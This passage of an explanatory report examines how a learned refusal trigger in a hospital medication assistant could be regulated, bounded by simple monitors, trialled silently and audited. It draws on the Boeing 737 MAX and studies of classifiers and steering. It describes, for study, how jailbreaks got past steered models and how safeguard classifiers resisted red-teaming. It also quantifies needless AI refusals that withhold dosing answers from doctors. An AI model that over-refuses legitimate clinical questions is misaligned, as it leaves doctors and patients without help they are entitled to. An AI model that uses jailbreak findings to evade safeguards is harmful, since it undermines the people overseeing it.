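FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and AI companies among others, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It argues that without these, two makers could describe similar devices differently. It also wants the assessment to count both the harm from sending patients to hospital needlessly and the harm from failing to send those who need to go. Applied to triggers, this would mean that FDA counts false firings as well as misses.

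The Chamber also asks FDA to decide whether a function is a device before grading its risk, and says that the presence of safeguards should not settle that question. On this view, adding a trigger to the medication assistant would not by itself bring the assistant under device law or remove it. Covington points out that the paper leaves open whether a function is a device and doesn't explain how its grid relates to Classes I to III.

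A more basic difficulty is that Lenz says makers should derive their pass marks from written requirements but doesn't discuss how to write them for a device whose outputs vary. For the trigger, one of those requirements would be the definition of a dangerous request.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their tools, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is strong for a hidden detector, since a doctor who receives a refusal can't see the score, the threshold or the 40 examples behind it.

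There are few precedents for generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, says that FDA cleared a device called UpDoc in December 2025 with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. It describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as a generative AI device. A medication assistant that writes its own dosing answers would go further than UpDoc.

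### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from intended use, but it has no equivalent of the four-part American exemption. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

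Read literally, this puts the medication assistant in Class III, because a wrong dose can kill. Official guidance also considers how far the software drives treatment and how ill the patients are, which could lead to a lower class. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before sale. Rule 22 puts equipment that treats patients in Class III if its built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment, and lists automated external defibrillators as an example. Rule 22 wouldn't cover the medication assistant, which delivers no treatment, but it could cover a learned trigger that stopped an infusion pump.

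The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess the device. The medication assistant would qualify if it were in class IIa or higher. Its makers would need training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and would have to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum number of examples, but it would be hard to argue that 40 requests from one hospital are representative of several countries.

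These duties don't apply yet. The Act, passed in 2024, originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including triaging emergency patients, they moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission had proposed relaxing the software classes and removing medical devices from the part of the Act that directly imposes the high-risk duties. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so makers who sell the assistant in Europe before 2028 need clinical evidence for it, including evidence about its refusals.

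## Limiting the harm a wrong firing can do

The medication assistant's developers can't prove much about a detector fitted to 40 examples, but they can limit the harm it does when it is wrong. If a false firing delays a doctor by ten seconds, the hospital may be able to accept a false positive rate of 1%. If it can leave a patient in cardiac arrest without a dose, 1% is far too high. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an example of the harm that can result when a trigger has too much control over an aircraft.

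### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which FAA (2020) describes in its summary of the aircraft's review.

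MCAS was a trigger whose input was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and this angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which pushed the nose down.

MCAS, which contained no machine learning, used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any given flight, so a single bad sensor could make it fire. Pilots could counter the push with switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed again if the reading was still high.

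In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly for the last few. All 189 people aboard died.

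On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure, and after the crash it ordered airlines to follow a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. Four months later, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The flight data suggest that this crew also switched off the motor, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. They apparently switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

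MCAS was originally much weaker. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed and above a certain G-force. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

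Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and did not change the rating after the 2016 redesign. The House Transportation Committee notes that this rating did not require a second sensor. In setting it, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and not the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that none of the three crews who faced the fault responded as Boeing had assumed.

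The developers of the medication assistant could make the same mistake. They might test how doctors respond to a needless refusal by showing them one in a quiet office, whereas in a real emergency the refusal could appear while two monitors are sounding and someone is asking for the drug.

### What regulators required

The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020. Boeing had to keep MCAS or replace it with something comparable, because without it the aircraft would not meet the rules on control forces. The changes therefore limited when MCAS could fire and how much it could do:

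- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can fire only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

The new comparison would have blocked MCAS on both accident flights, when the sensors differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the aircraft. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is right, so MCAS does not activate when they disagree. That is reasonable for MCAS because airliners rarely fly in the conditions where it is needed. The comparison would not help if both sensors had the same error.

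The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. By that standard, the hospital can't count the doctor's ability to phone the pharmacy as protection against a needless refusal during a cardiac arrest.

Boeing had already used these protections in a version of MCAS on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could also turn it off by pulling back on the control column.

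The medication assistant's developers could limit their trigger in similar ways. At present, a palliative-care doctor who rewords a morphine question five times may get five refusals. The developers could have the trigger refuse once, then show the answer with a warning if the doctor confirms the patient and the dose. They could also have it withhold only the dose from the answer. If the hospital later connects the trigger to its ordering system, so that a refusal also blocks the prescription, the developers should repeat the whole hazard assessment.

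### A simple monitor around a complex function

Aviation engineers have a general design, called run-time assurance, for using software they can't fully verify. An early form, the simplex architecture, protected an aircraft or machine from an experimental controller. The current industry standard is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the standard's architecture.

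In this design, an untrusted function does the normal work. It can be a neural network or a commercial product not developed to aviation standards. A simple monitor checks whether the system is about to leave a safe region. If it is, a switch disconnects the untrusted function and hands control to a verified fallback.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay above 500 feet. The monitor can't wait until the drone reaches 500 feet, because the fallback needs time to stop the descent. If the drone descends at speed v, the switch takes t seconds and the fallback can slow the descent at a rate a, the monitor must act at a height of

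500 + vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 feet per second, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 12.5 feet per second squared, this is 500 + 50 + 100 = 650 feet. Engineers can check this calculation, the altitude sensor and the fallback without knowing anything about the neural network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component "may still contain surprises", but relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety.

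The medication assistant could use the same design, with the language model as the untrusted function. The model would fill in fields for the drug, dose, unit and route instead of writing free text. Ordinary code would then compare the dose with the hospital's limit for a patient of that age and weight. If the dose was within the limit, the code would print the answer from the checked fields. Otherwise, the doctor would see the handbook entry. This monitor would catch a tenfold overdose however the doctor phrased the question, but it would miss a normal dose of the wrong drug because that dose would be within the limit.

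The whole safety argument depends on the monitor. The scope of ASTM's standard states that run-time assurance components must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. If the untrusted function can cause a hazardous failure, the monitor would normally need level B. That rules out a learned detector for now, even though it can read free text and may recognise dangers that no rule covers.

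Catching ten out of ten dangerous test requests shows only that the detector reduces harmful answers by a factor of at least 3.9, but the hospital group's aviation-style target requires a factor of about 400. A detector with such weak evidence would need its own verified monitor.

The learned trigger is better placed on the untrusted side, where simple code can limit it. For example, the code could count refusals on each ward and, after two in one eight-hour shift, restrict the trigger to warnings until someone has reviewed the refusals.

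At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the hospital group's trigger fires about 110 times a day, including correct firings. If these are spread evenly over 1,000 wards and three shifts, the average is 0.0365 per ward and shift. The chance of two or more on a given ward in a given shift is

1 − e^(−0.0365)(1 + 0.0365) ≈ 0.065%

so the limit would apply by chance about twice a day in the whole group. Now suppose the detector works badly in a new neonatal unit and refuses 10% of harmless questions there. The unit would get about three refusals per shift, and the limit would probably take effect on the first day. The developers wouldn't have to predict what was unusual about neonatal questions. The drawback is that a ward with several truly dangerous requests would also lose its automatic refusals, so the warnings have to remain.

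### Fallback modes in medical devices

Some medical devices measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. For instance, one might read a patient's blood pressure and change the rate at which a pump delivers a drug. In its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, FDA asks makers of such devices to consider what happens when a sensor fails or gives misleading readings, and to design fallback modes for when automatic control can't continue safely.

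Choosing a fallback mode takes medical judgement. If the pressure sensor comes loose, the pump could stop, keep its last rate, or change to a fixed rate until a nurse takes over. A patient who depends on the drug could collapse if the pump stops. Keeping the last rate would be dangerous if the faulty reading had already driven it too high. The right choice depends on the drug and on how quickly someone can reach the patient. The nurse also needs to know that automatic control has stopped and what rate the pump is using.

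The guidance is a useful model, though it doesn't cover the medication assistant, which delivers no treatment. The assistant's fallback state is currently a bare refusal, which gives the doctor no useful information. The developers could instead have it show the relevant page of the drug handbook and the on-call pharmacist's number.

Limiting this harm could decide whether the trigger is worth having. In the earlier risk calculation, the trigger left patients slightly worse off if one needless refusal in 100 hurt someone, but was clearly worthwhile if only one in 1,000 did. A handbook page could reduce the rate that much without any change to the detector.

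### Asking a second classifier

Another way to limit the harm a weak detector can do is to have it trigger a second check instead of acting directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this, which Anthropic built to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

An activation probe reads every conversation as Claude writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model. It then combines the two scores:

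z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system refuses only if the combined score is high enough. Because the probe firing leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, the developers can set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have refused about one request in 18, about 110 times as many as the full system.

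The system also resisted attacks well. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get around it and found one serious weakness. None found a method that worked on all eight test questions.

Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. Most of the drop to 0.05% has causes other than the use of two stages. When Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs on production traffic, a system in the style of the first version refused 0.073%. A single large classifier that read the whole conversation refused 0.038%, slightly less than the final two-stage system. The two stages mainly saved computation, using about one-fortieth as much as the single large classifier.

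For a developer with few examples, the advantage is that the second check can use information the detector lacks. The medication assistant's 40-example detector could flag 5% of questions, and a language model could then read each one together with the patient's chart and the hospital's dose limits. A palliative-care question would probably set off the detector, but the chart could show that the patient has taken opioids for months.

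The second check can't catch dangerous requests that the detector misses, because it only runs on requests the detector flags. The developers would still need to test the low threshold on dangerous requests to show that it catches nearly all of them. Anthropic's probe was also trained on far more than 40 examples, so its results don't show how well a detector trained on so few would do in the same role.

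### When both checks make the same mistake

Suppose the system refuses only if two checks both fire, and each one fires on 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, both fire on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of harmless requests. If they always make the same errors, they still fire together on 1%, and the second check has achieved nothing. For anything in between, with a correlation ρ between their errors, the rate is

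p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the false positive rate of each check. The same formula gives the combined sensitivity if p stands for each check's sensitivity. The table applies it to the hospital group's 100,000 questions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, with a sensitivity of 95% for each check.

| Correlation between errors | False positive rate | False refusals per day | Dangerous requests stopped per day |
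|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 505 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the checks makes false refusals about 11 times as common as with independent checks. Some correlation is likely, because when one classifier flags a harmless question as dangerous, another often does too.

Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their probe and an external classifier than between the scores of two external classifiers. That is encouraging, since all of them had learned from the same kind of data. But the comparison used attempts to break the safeguards, so it suggests that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks and gives little evidence about whether they flag the same harmless questions. They also report that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

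The hospital can measure this by running the second check on harmless requests that the first has already flagged. If the two are independent, the second will fire on about 1% of them. If it fires on 30%, the combined false positive rate is 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% expected from independent checks. Testing the second check on ordinary questions would not reveal how often both checks misfire on the same request.

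Checks that use different information are less likely to fail together. A probe that reads the model's activations and a program that looks up the dose in a table share little information, but both could still fail if the patient's chart contains the wrong weight.

### What steering changes besides its target

The action itself can also have unexpected effects. Activation steering changes the model's activations, and the answer the model then writes may differ from the normal one in ways nobody intended. A fixed refusal always has the same wording, so the developers know exactly what a false firing will show the doctor.

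In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to make the models less likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. They fitted each method to 256 training examples and included examples of correct refusals so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests.

By the usual tests, most of the methods worked. The models answered more of the harmless questions, their scores on general knowledge and maths barely changed, and they still refused most harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to get around a model's safeguards. They combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests and scored how safe the answers were, with 1 as the best score. These are the results for the difference-of-means method:

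| Model | Harmful requests, before → after steering | With jailbreaks, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering lowered the safety score by only 0.04 on plain harmful requests, but halved it when jailbreaks were added. Goyal and Daumé offer a plausible explanation. In the one model whose activations they plotted, harmful requests with a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering harmless questions also made it answer the jailbroken ones.

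This result shows that a side effect can stay hidden until someone tests unusual inputs. It doesn't mean that steering would make the medication assistant easier to jailbreak, because the assistant would steer towards refusal. Steering can also affect accuracy. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow the information in a prompt more faithfully, the models became easier to mislead with irrelevant information. A medical model steered this way might rely too heavily on an old note in the patient's chart.

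Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviour. They steered three models to change how often they gave harmful answers, made things up or showed bias, and then measured what else changed. Their measure of these side effects, which they call entanglement, is

√((1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)²)

taken over n sets of questions about behaviours they had not tried to change. Squaring the differences stops gains on one set from cancelling losses on another.

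Reasoning ability barely changed, with entanglement below 2%, so a developer who checked only reasoning scores would have missed nearly all of the side effects. Social behaviour, such as whether a model flatters the user, worsened the most, by as much as 76%. Steering against made-up answers also shifted political opinions, to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B.

Conditional steering should reduce these effects because it leaves most inputs unsteered. But Siu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B became partly jailbroken and much more biased when they used it to reduce one kind of made-up answer.

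Another approach is to vary the strength of the push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-off decision with a number h between 0 and 1, which a small classifier computes for every token. The new activations are

(1 − h) × original activations + h × steered activations

If the classifier is unsure and gives 0.5, the activations move only halfway, which limits the effect of a doubtful detection. The method also reduced toxic text with less damage to general performance than conditional steering.

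A half-strength correction makes sense for toxic language, since a slightly politer sentence is still useful. But if a dosing answer is steered at half strength, it could be vague about the dose or leave out a warning, and the doctor would have no way of knowing that the trigger had fired. The doctor would at least see a needless refusal, so when a trigger has little evidence behind it, a fixed message that the doctor can recognise and bypass is safer than a steered medical answer.

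### Is a weak trigger better than none?

A developer might accept all these weaknesses and still argue for letting the trigger act now rather than waiting for a better detector, because without it every dangerous request reaches the model. Even a detector with a sensitivity of 43%, like the best high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues, would stop about four of the hospital group's ten dangerous requests a day.

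The argument is strong when a miss would be disastrous and a false firing does little harm. That is roughly why Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and refined the filter later. A student who gets no answer to a biology question can usually look it up, while help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths.

In a hospital, a missed dangerous request and a needless refusal can both cause deaths. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector that catches 43% of dangerous requests makes about 230 needless refusals for each dangerous request it stops, so using it is justified only if a miss does more than 230 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

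This comparison assumes that people behave the same way with the trigger as without it. Suppose doctors and pharmacists catch nine in ten harmful answers when there is no trigger, and relax once they know that one is running. If the trigger has sensitivity s and staff now catch a share c of what it misses, the share of dangerous requests that lead to harm is

(1 − s)(1 − c)

Without the trigger, that share is 10%. Even if its false firings do no harm, the trigger does more harm than good when c is below 1 − 0.1/(1 − s).

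| Trigger's sensitivity | Patients are worse off if staff catch less than |
|---|---|
| 43% | 82% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

With a sensitivity of 90%, the trigger would do no worse than staff did before, even if staff stopped checking completely. With a sensitivity of 43%, the whole benefit is lost if the share that staff catch falls from 90% to 82%. Weak triggers therefore depend most on people staying alert, and doctors can't tell from the screen how weak the trigger is.

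False firings make this worse through alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alarms that are usually wrong. More than 99% of this trigger's refusals would be needless, so doctors would soon learn to reword their questions until they got an answer. If they also did this after half of the correct refusals, the effective sensitivity would fall from 43% to 21.5%. Staff would then have to keep catching at least 87% of harmful answers, instead of 82%, for the trigger to be useful.

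Managers can also rely on a trigger too much. A hospital that believes it has an overdose filter may open the assistant to more wards or cut back on pharmacists' checks. Boeing made a similar mistake when it assessed MCAS. It counted on the pilots as the safeguard, which helped justify a design with one sensor.

The hospital could also use the detector only to select questions for a pharmacist to read, while every doctor still gets an answer immediately. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 1,000 questions a day. At one minute each, reading them would take about 17 hours, or roughly two pharmacists' shifts. A pharmacist who saw a dangerous dose would call the ward to stop anyone giving it. The call would often come too late for drugs that nurses give within minutes, so the hospital would still need fixed dose limits for those. For most other drugs, the detector would find about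 four in ten dangerous requests, and the hospital would not have to refuse any questions.

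## Silent trial, independent audit and approval of changes

A trigger that passes its laboratory tests can still fail on the wards, because live questions differ from test questions in ways nobody anticipated. The hospital can look for these failures by running the trigger on live questions and recording its decisions without letting it act. Researchers call this a silent trial, or shadow mode.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends a silent stage before an AI system's output may affect any patient. According to the guide, American ethics boards can usually give such a study an expedited review, but they must also determine whether the software is a medical device. For aviation training, EASA's concept paper *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* similarly calls for an overlap period when an organisation adopts an AI system, to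 confirm that the system performs safely.

### Reviewing what the trigger would have done

Suppose the medication assistant's trigger caught all ten of its held-back dangerous requests in the laboratory. Those ten came from the same incident reports as its training examples, and on the wards the trigger catches only 70% of dangerous requests. The hospital group doesn't know this and runs the trigger silently for 30 days, during which staff send 3 million questions, 300 of them dangerous. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the trigger would have refused 210 dangerous requests and about 3,000 harmless ones.

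At one minute each, pharmacists can read all of these in about 54 hours. They should read them mixed with questions that didn't set off the trigger, without knowing which is which. If they find a dangerous answer that a doctor might still act on, they have to call the ward. The call doesn't spoil the measurement, because the detector has already scored the question.

The pharmacists should judge separately whether the request matches the written definition of a dangerous one and whether a refusal would have been right for that patient. The two answers can differ. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study of MedAware, a machine-learning system that produced 10,668 medication alerts from the records of two Boston medical centres. Reviewers checked a random sample against patients' charts. They found that 92% of the alerts were accurate according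 to the data in the record, but only 79.7% were clinically valid.

### Finding the misses

The trigger's 90 misses are much harder to find, because they are scattered among nearly 3 million questions on which it stayed silent. If pharmacists read a random 3,000 of those, there is a 91% chance that they find no misses. By the rule of three, they could then conclude only that fewer than 0.1% of the silent questions were dangerous. There could still be almost 3,000 misses, so the trigger's sensitivity could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. To show a sensitivity of 95%, the pharmacists would have to read about 660,000 silent questions and find no misses, which would take 11,000 hours.

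They can do better by reading more of the questions where misses are likely. They divide the silent questions into groups, read a random sample from each, and estimate the total as

misses ≈ Σ Nⱼdⱼ/nⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of questions in group j, nⱼ the number they read, and dⱼ the number of those that were dangerous. The results might look like this:

| Silent questions | Total | Read | Dangerous | Estimated misses |
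|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above the hospital's fixed limit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Score just below the threshold | 30,000 | 3,000 | 4 | 40 |
| All others | 2,964,790 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

After about 133 hours of reading, the estimate is 65 misses, but the last group could still contain up to about 2,960 more. This sampling works well for misses near the threshold but badly for a kind of overdose that the detector ignores completely.

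The hospital's own records of errors are a better source. If doctors and pharmacists catch nine in ten harmful answers and write each one down, they will record about 270 dangerous requests in the month without help from the trigger. The developers can then look up the trigger's decision on each. If it would have fired on 189 of the 270, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 75%. The true sensitivity may be lower, because staff and the trigger may both catch the obvious errors, and overdoses that nobody noticed are missing from the records.

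### What published silent trials found

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. A research team in Toronto then ran it silently on 523 kidneys while doctors treated the patients as usual, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its specificity fell to zero while its sensitivity rose to 100%, which would have looked perfect on its own.

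Kwong and colleagues first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The medication assistant might fail in a similar way if a records system writes "µg" where the training requests had "mcg".

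The team then added the first trial's images to the training set and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The version that also used the patient's age and the kidney's side had an AUROC of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 97%, but its specificity was only 54%, so it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that needed no surgery. Doctors may accept that false-positive rate from a tool that advises them, but it would be far too high for a trigger that acts by itself.

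Few other studies exist to compare this with. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals oversee it after development. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and many concerned medical images. In one, by Schinkel and colleagues, a model's performance stayed stable while researchers withheld its output from clinicians. El Arab and colleagues also cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in what researchers mean by the term. A developer who reports a successful silent trial should therefore state how long it ran, how many cases people reviewed and how they looked for misses.

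A silent trial also can't show how people respond to a trigger. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, clinicians saw a language model's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with a red alert and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of those cases. The panel rated only cases with a red alert, so its ratings don't show how many errors the model failed to flag.

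### The safety case

By now the developers have a hazard assessment and the results of tests and a silent trial. A safety case connects these into an argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a body of evidence together with a clear and defensible argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards and regulations for nuclear power, air traffic control and medical devices already call for safety cases.

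The argument starts from a claim, such as "on adult wards, patients are safer with the trigger than without it". The developers break this into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with direct evidence, such as "the trigger refuses fewer than 0.1% of harmless questions". They also write down the context and assumptions. If the context changes, for instance if the hospital adds a neonatal unit, the argument no longer holds.

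Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, developed a method for building such arguments called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each with a template argument that developers fill in while they build the system. They go back to an earlier stage when a result calls for it. For the medication assistant, the stages might look like this:

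| AMLAS stage | Claim about the trigger | Evidence | Where an auditor could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The developers know what harm each error can do | Hazard assessment of misses and false firings | Did they assess emergencies separately? |
| Requirements | The error limits follow from the hazards | Calculation of the allowed rates | Do staff really catch nine in ten harmful answers? |
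| Data | The examples represent dangerous requests | Source and labels of all 40 | Incident reports contain only errors that somebody noticed |
| Model learning | The developers chose the detector soundly | Record of every layer and threshold they tried | Did they use test requests to choose? |
| Verification | The trigger meets its limits on new requests | Tests on requests from other hospitals | Are many test requests variations on a few incidents? |
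| Deployment | It also meets them on the wards | Silent trial | Did the trial include nights, weekends and every type of ward? |

An auditor who questions one assumption could change the safety case more than one who repeats every test. For example, the aviation-style calculation allowed a miss rate of 0.24% on the assumption that staff catch nine in ten harmful answers. If they catch only half, the limit falls to 0.048%, and the developers must show that the trigger catches all of about 6,200 dangerous test requests instead of 1,250.

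Paterson and colleagues also distinguish safety from accuracy. In their main example, a self-driving car correctly identifies a road sign that applies only to traffic leaving at the next exit, but can still cause a crash by stopping on the motorway. Similarly, a trigger that correctly recognises a very large morphine dose can harm a palliative-care patient.

AMLAS covers only part of the medication assistant. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples before use, and say that generative models are not their main concern. The detector fits that description, but the language model underneath it doesn't. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, so completing the template doesn't prove that the reasoning in it is sound.

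### What an auditor needs to see

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so the hospital needs an auditor from outside the project to look for faults in the case. The auditor should start with where the data came from. For each of the 40 dangerous requests, the developers should be able to give the incident, the ward, the date, the pharmacists who labelled the request and whether they disagreed. The auditor can then check that no incident supplied requests for both training and testing.

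The auditor also needs the frozen version of the trigger, which includes the 4,096 numbers in r, the threshold τ, the exact language model, the layer, the pooling method, the instructions the model receives before each question, and every step that prepares the text. The kidney trial shows how much one such step can matter. The auditor can check that the hospital is running the version it tested by putting 1,000 logged questions through the frozen copy and comparing the scores with those in the log.

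The auditor can't interpret successful tests without knowing about the failed ones, which developers tend to leave out of their reports. A result of 59 out of 59 is good evidence on a first attempt but much weaker evidence on a twentieth. For the same reason, the developers should list every threshold they used, with the date, the reason and the data behind it. If they raised the threshold after reading the silent trial's results, those results can't also confirm the new value.

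Auditors should check summaries against the figures they are based on. Kwong and colleagues write that their final model's specificity was above 50% in every subgroup, but their table shows 48% for children with swelling in the left kidney. The difference is small and hardly affects their conclusion. In a trigger's safety case, the same kind of error could hide a department's failure to meet a limit.

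It also helps if the auditor brings new test requests. Pharmacists at another hospital could write 59 dangerous requests and a harmless counterpart to each, so the audit covers false firings as well as misses.

### When the language model changes

Suppose the supplier now replaces the language model. The detector's direction r was right for the old model's activations, and the new model may represent the same requests quite differently. In a simple case, the new activations are a rotated copy of the old ones, h′ = Qh. The detector then computes

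r · Qh = (Qᵀr) · h

which is the score that the old activations would get along a different direction, Qᵀr. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between that direction and r is typically about 0.01. The new model would contain just as much information about overdoses as the old one, but the detector would be guessing. A real replacement may not even have the same number of dimensions.

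A small update to the same model usually does less damage. In the study of frozen guardrail probes, updates changed the share of harmless prompts that scored above the threshold but left the ranking mostly intact.

In both cases, the labelled requests, the hazard assessment and the definition of a dangerous request remain useful. The measured error rates apply only to the old model and detector together, so they lapse unless somebody shows that they still hold. The hospital can test this by replaying the silent trial's questions through the new version. For harmless questions,

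new false positive rate ≤ old false positive rate + share of decisions that changed

A computer can find the changed decisions without a pharmacist. Pharmacists then need to read only those, because the trigger's accuracy on the others is the same as before. If 600 of the 3 million decisions changed, reading them would take ten hours.

The replay can't show whether doctors will ask the new model different questions, so a short new silent trial would still be sensible. The hospital must also know when the model has changed. If it rents the model over the internet, its contract should fix the version or require notice of every update.

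### Getting changes approved in advance

If the medication assistant is a medical device in the United States, a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to FDA. Since December 2022, the law has let makers skip the new submission for some changes if FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), explains how to write such a plan for AI.

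A plan's three parts describe each planned change, explain how the maker will make, test and release it, and assess the benefits and risks of all the changes, separately and together. FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. A new language model would be hard to include, because nobody can describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet.

The maker has to set the acceptance criteria before the test and keep the test data away from the people developing the new version. If a change fails, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it finds a cause for the failure that is unrelated to the plan. An auditor should look closely at any repeat, since a motivated developer can often find such a cause.

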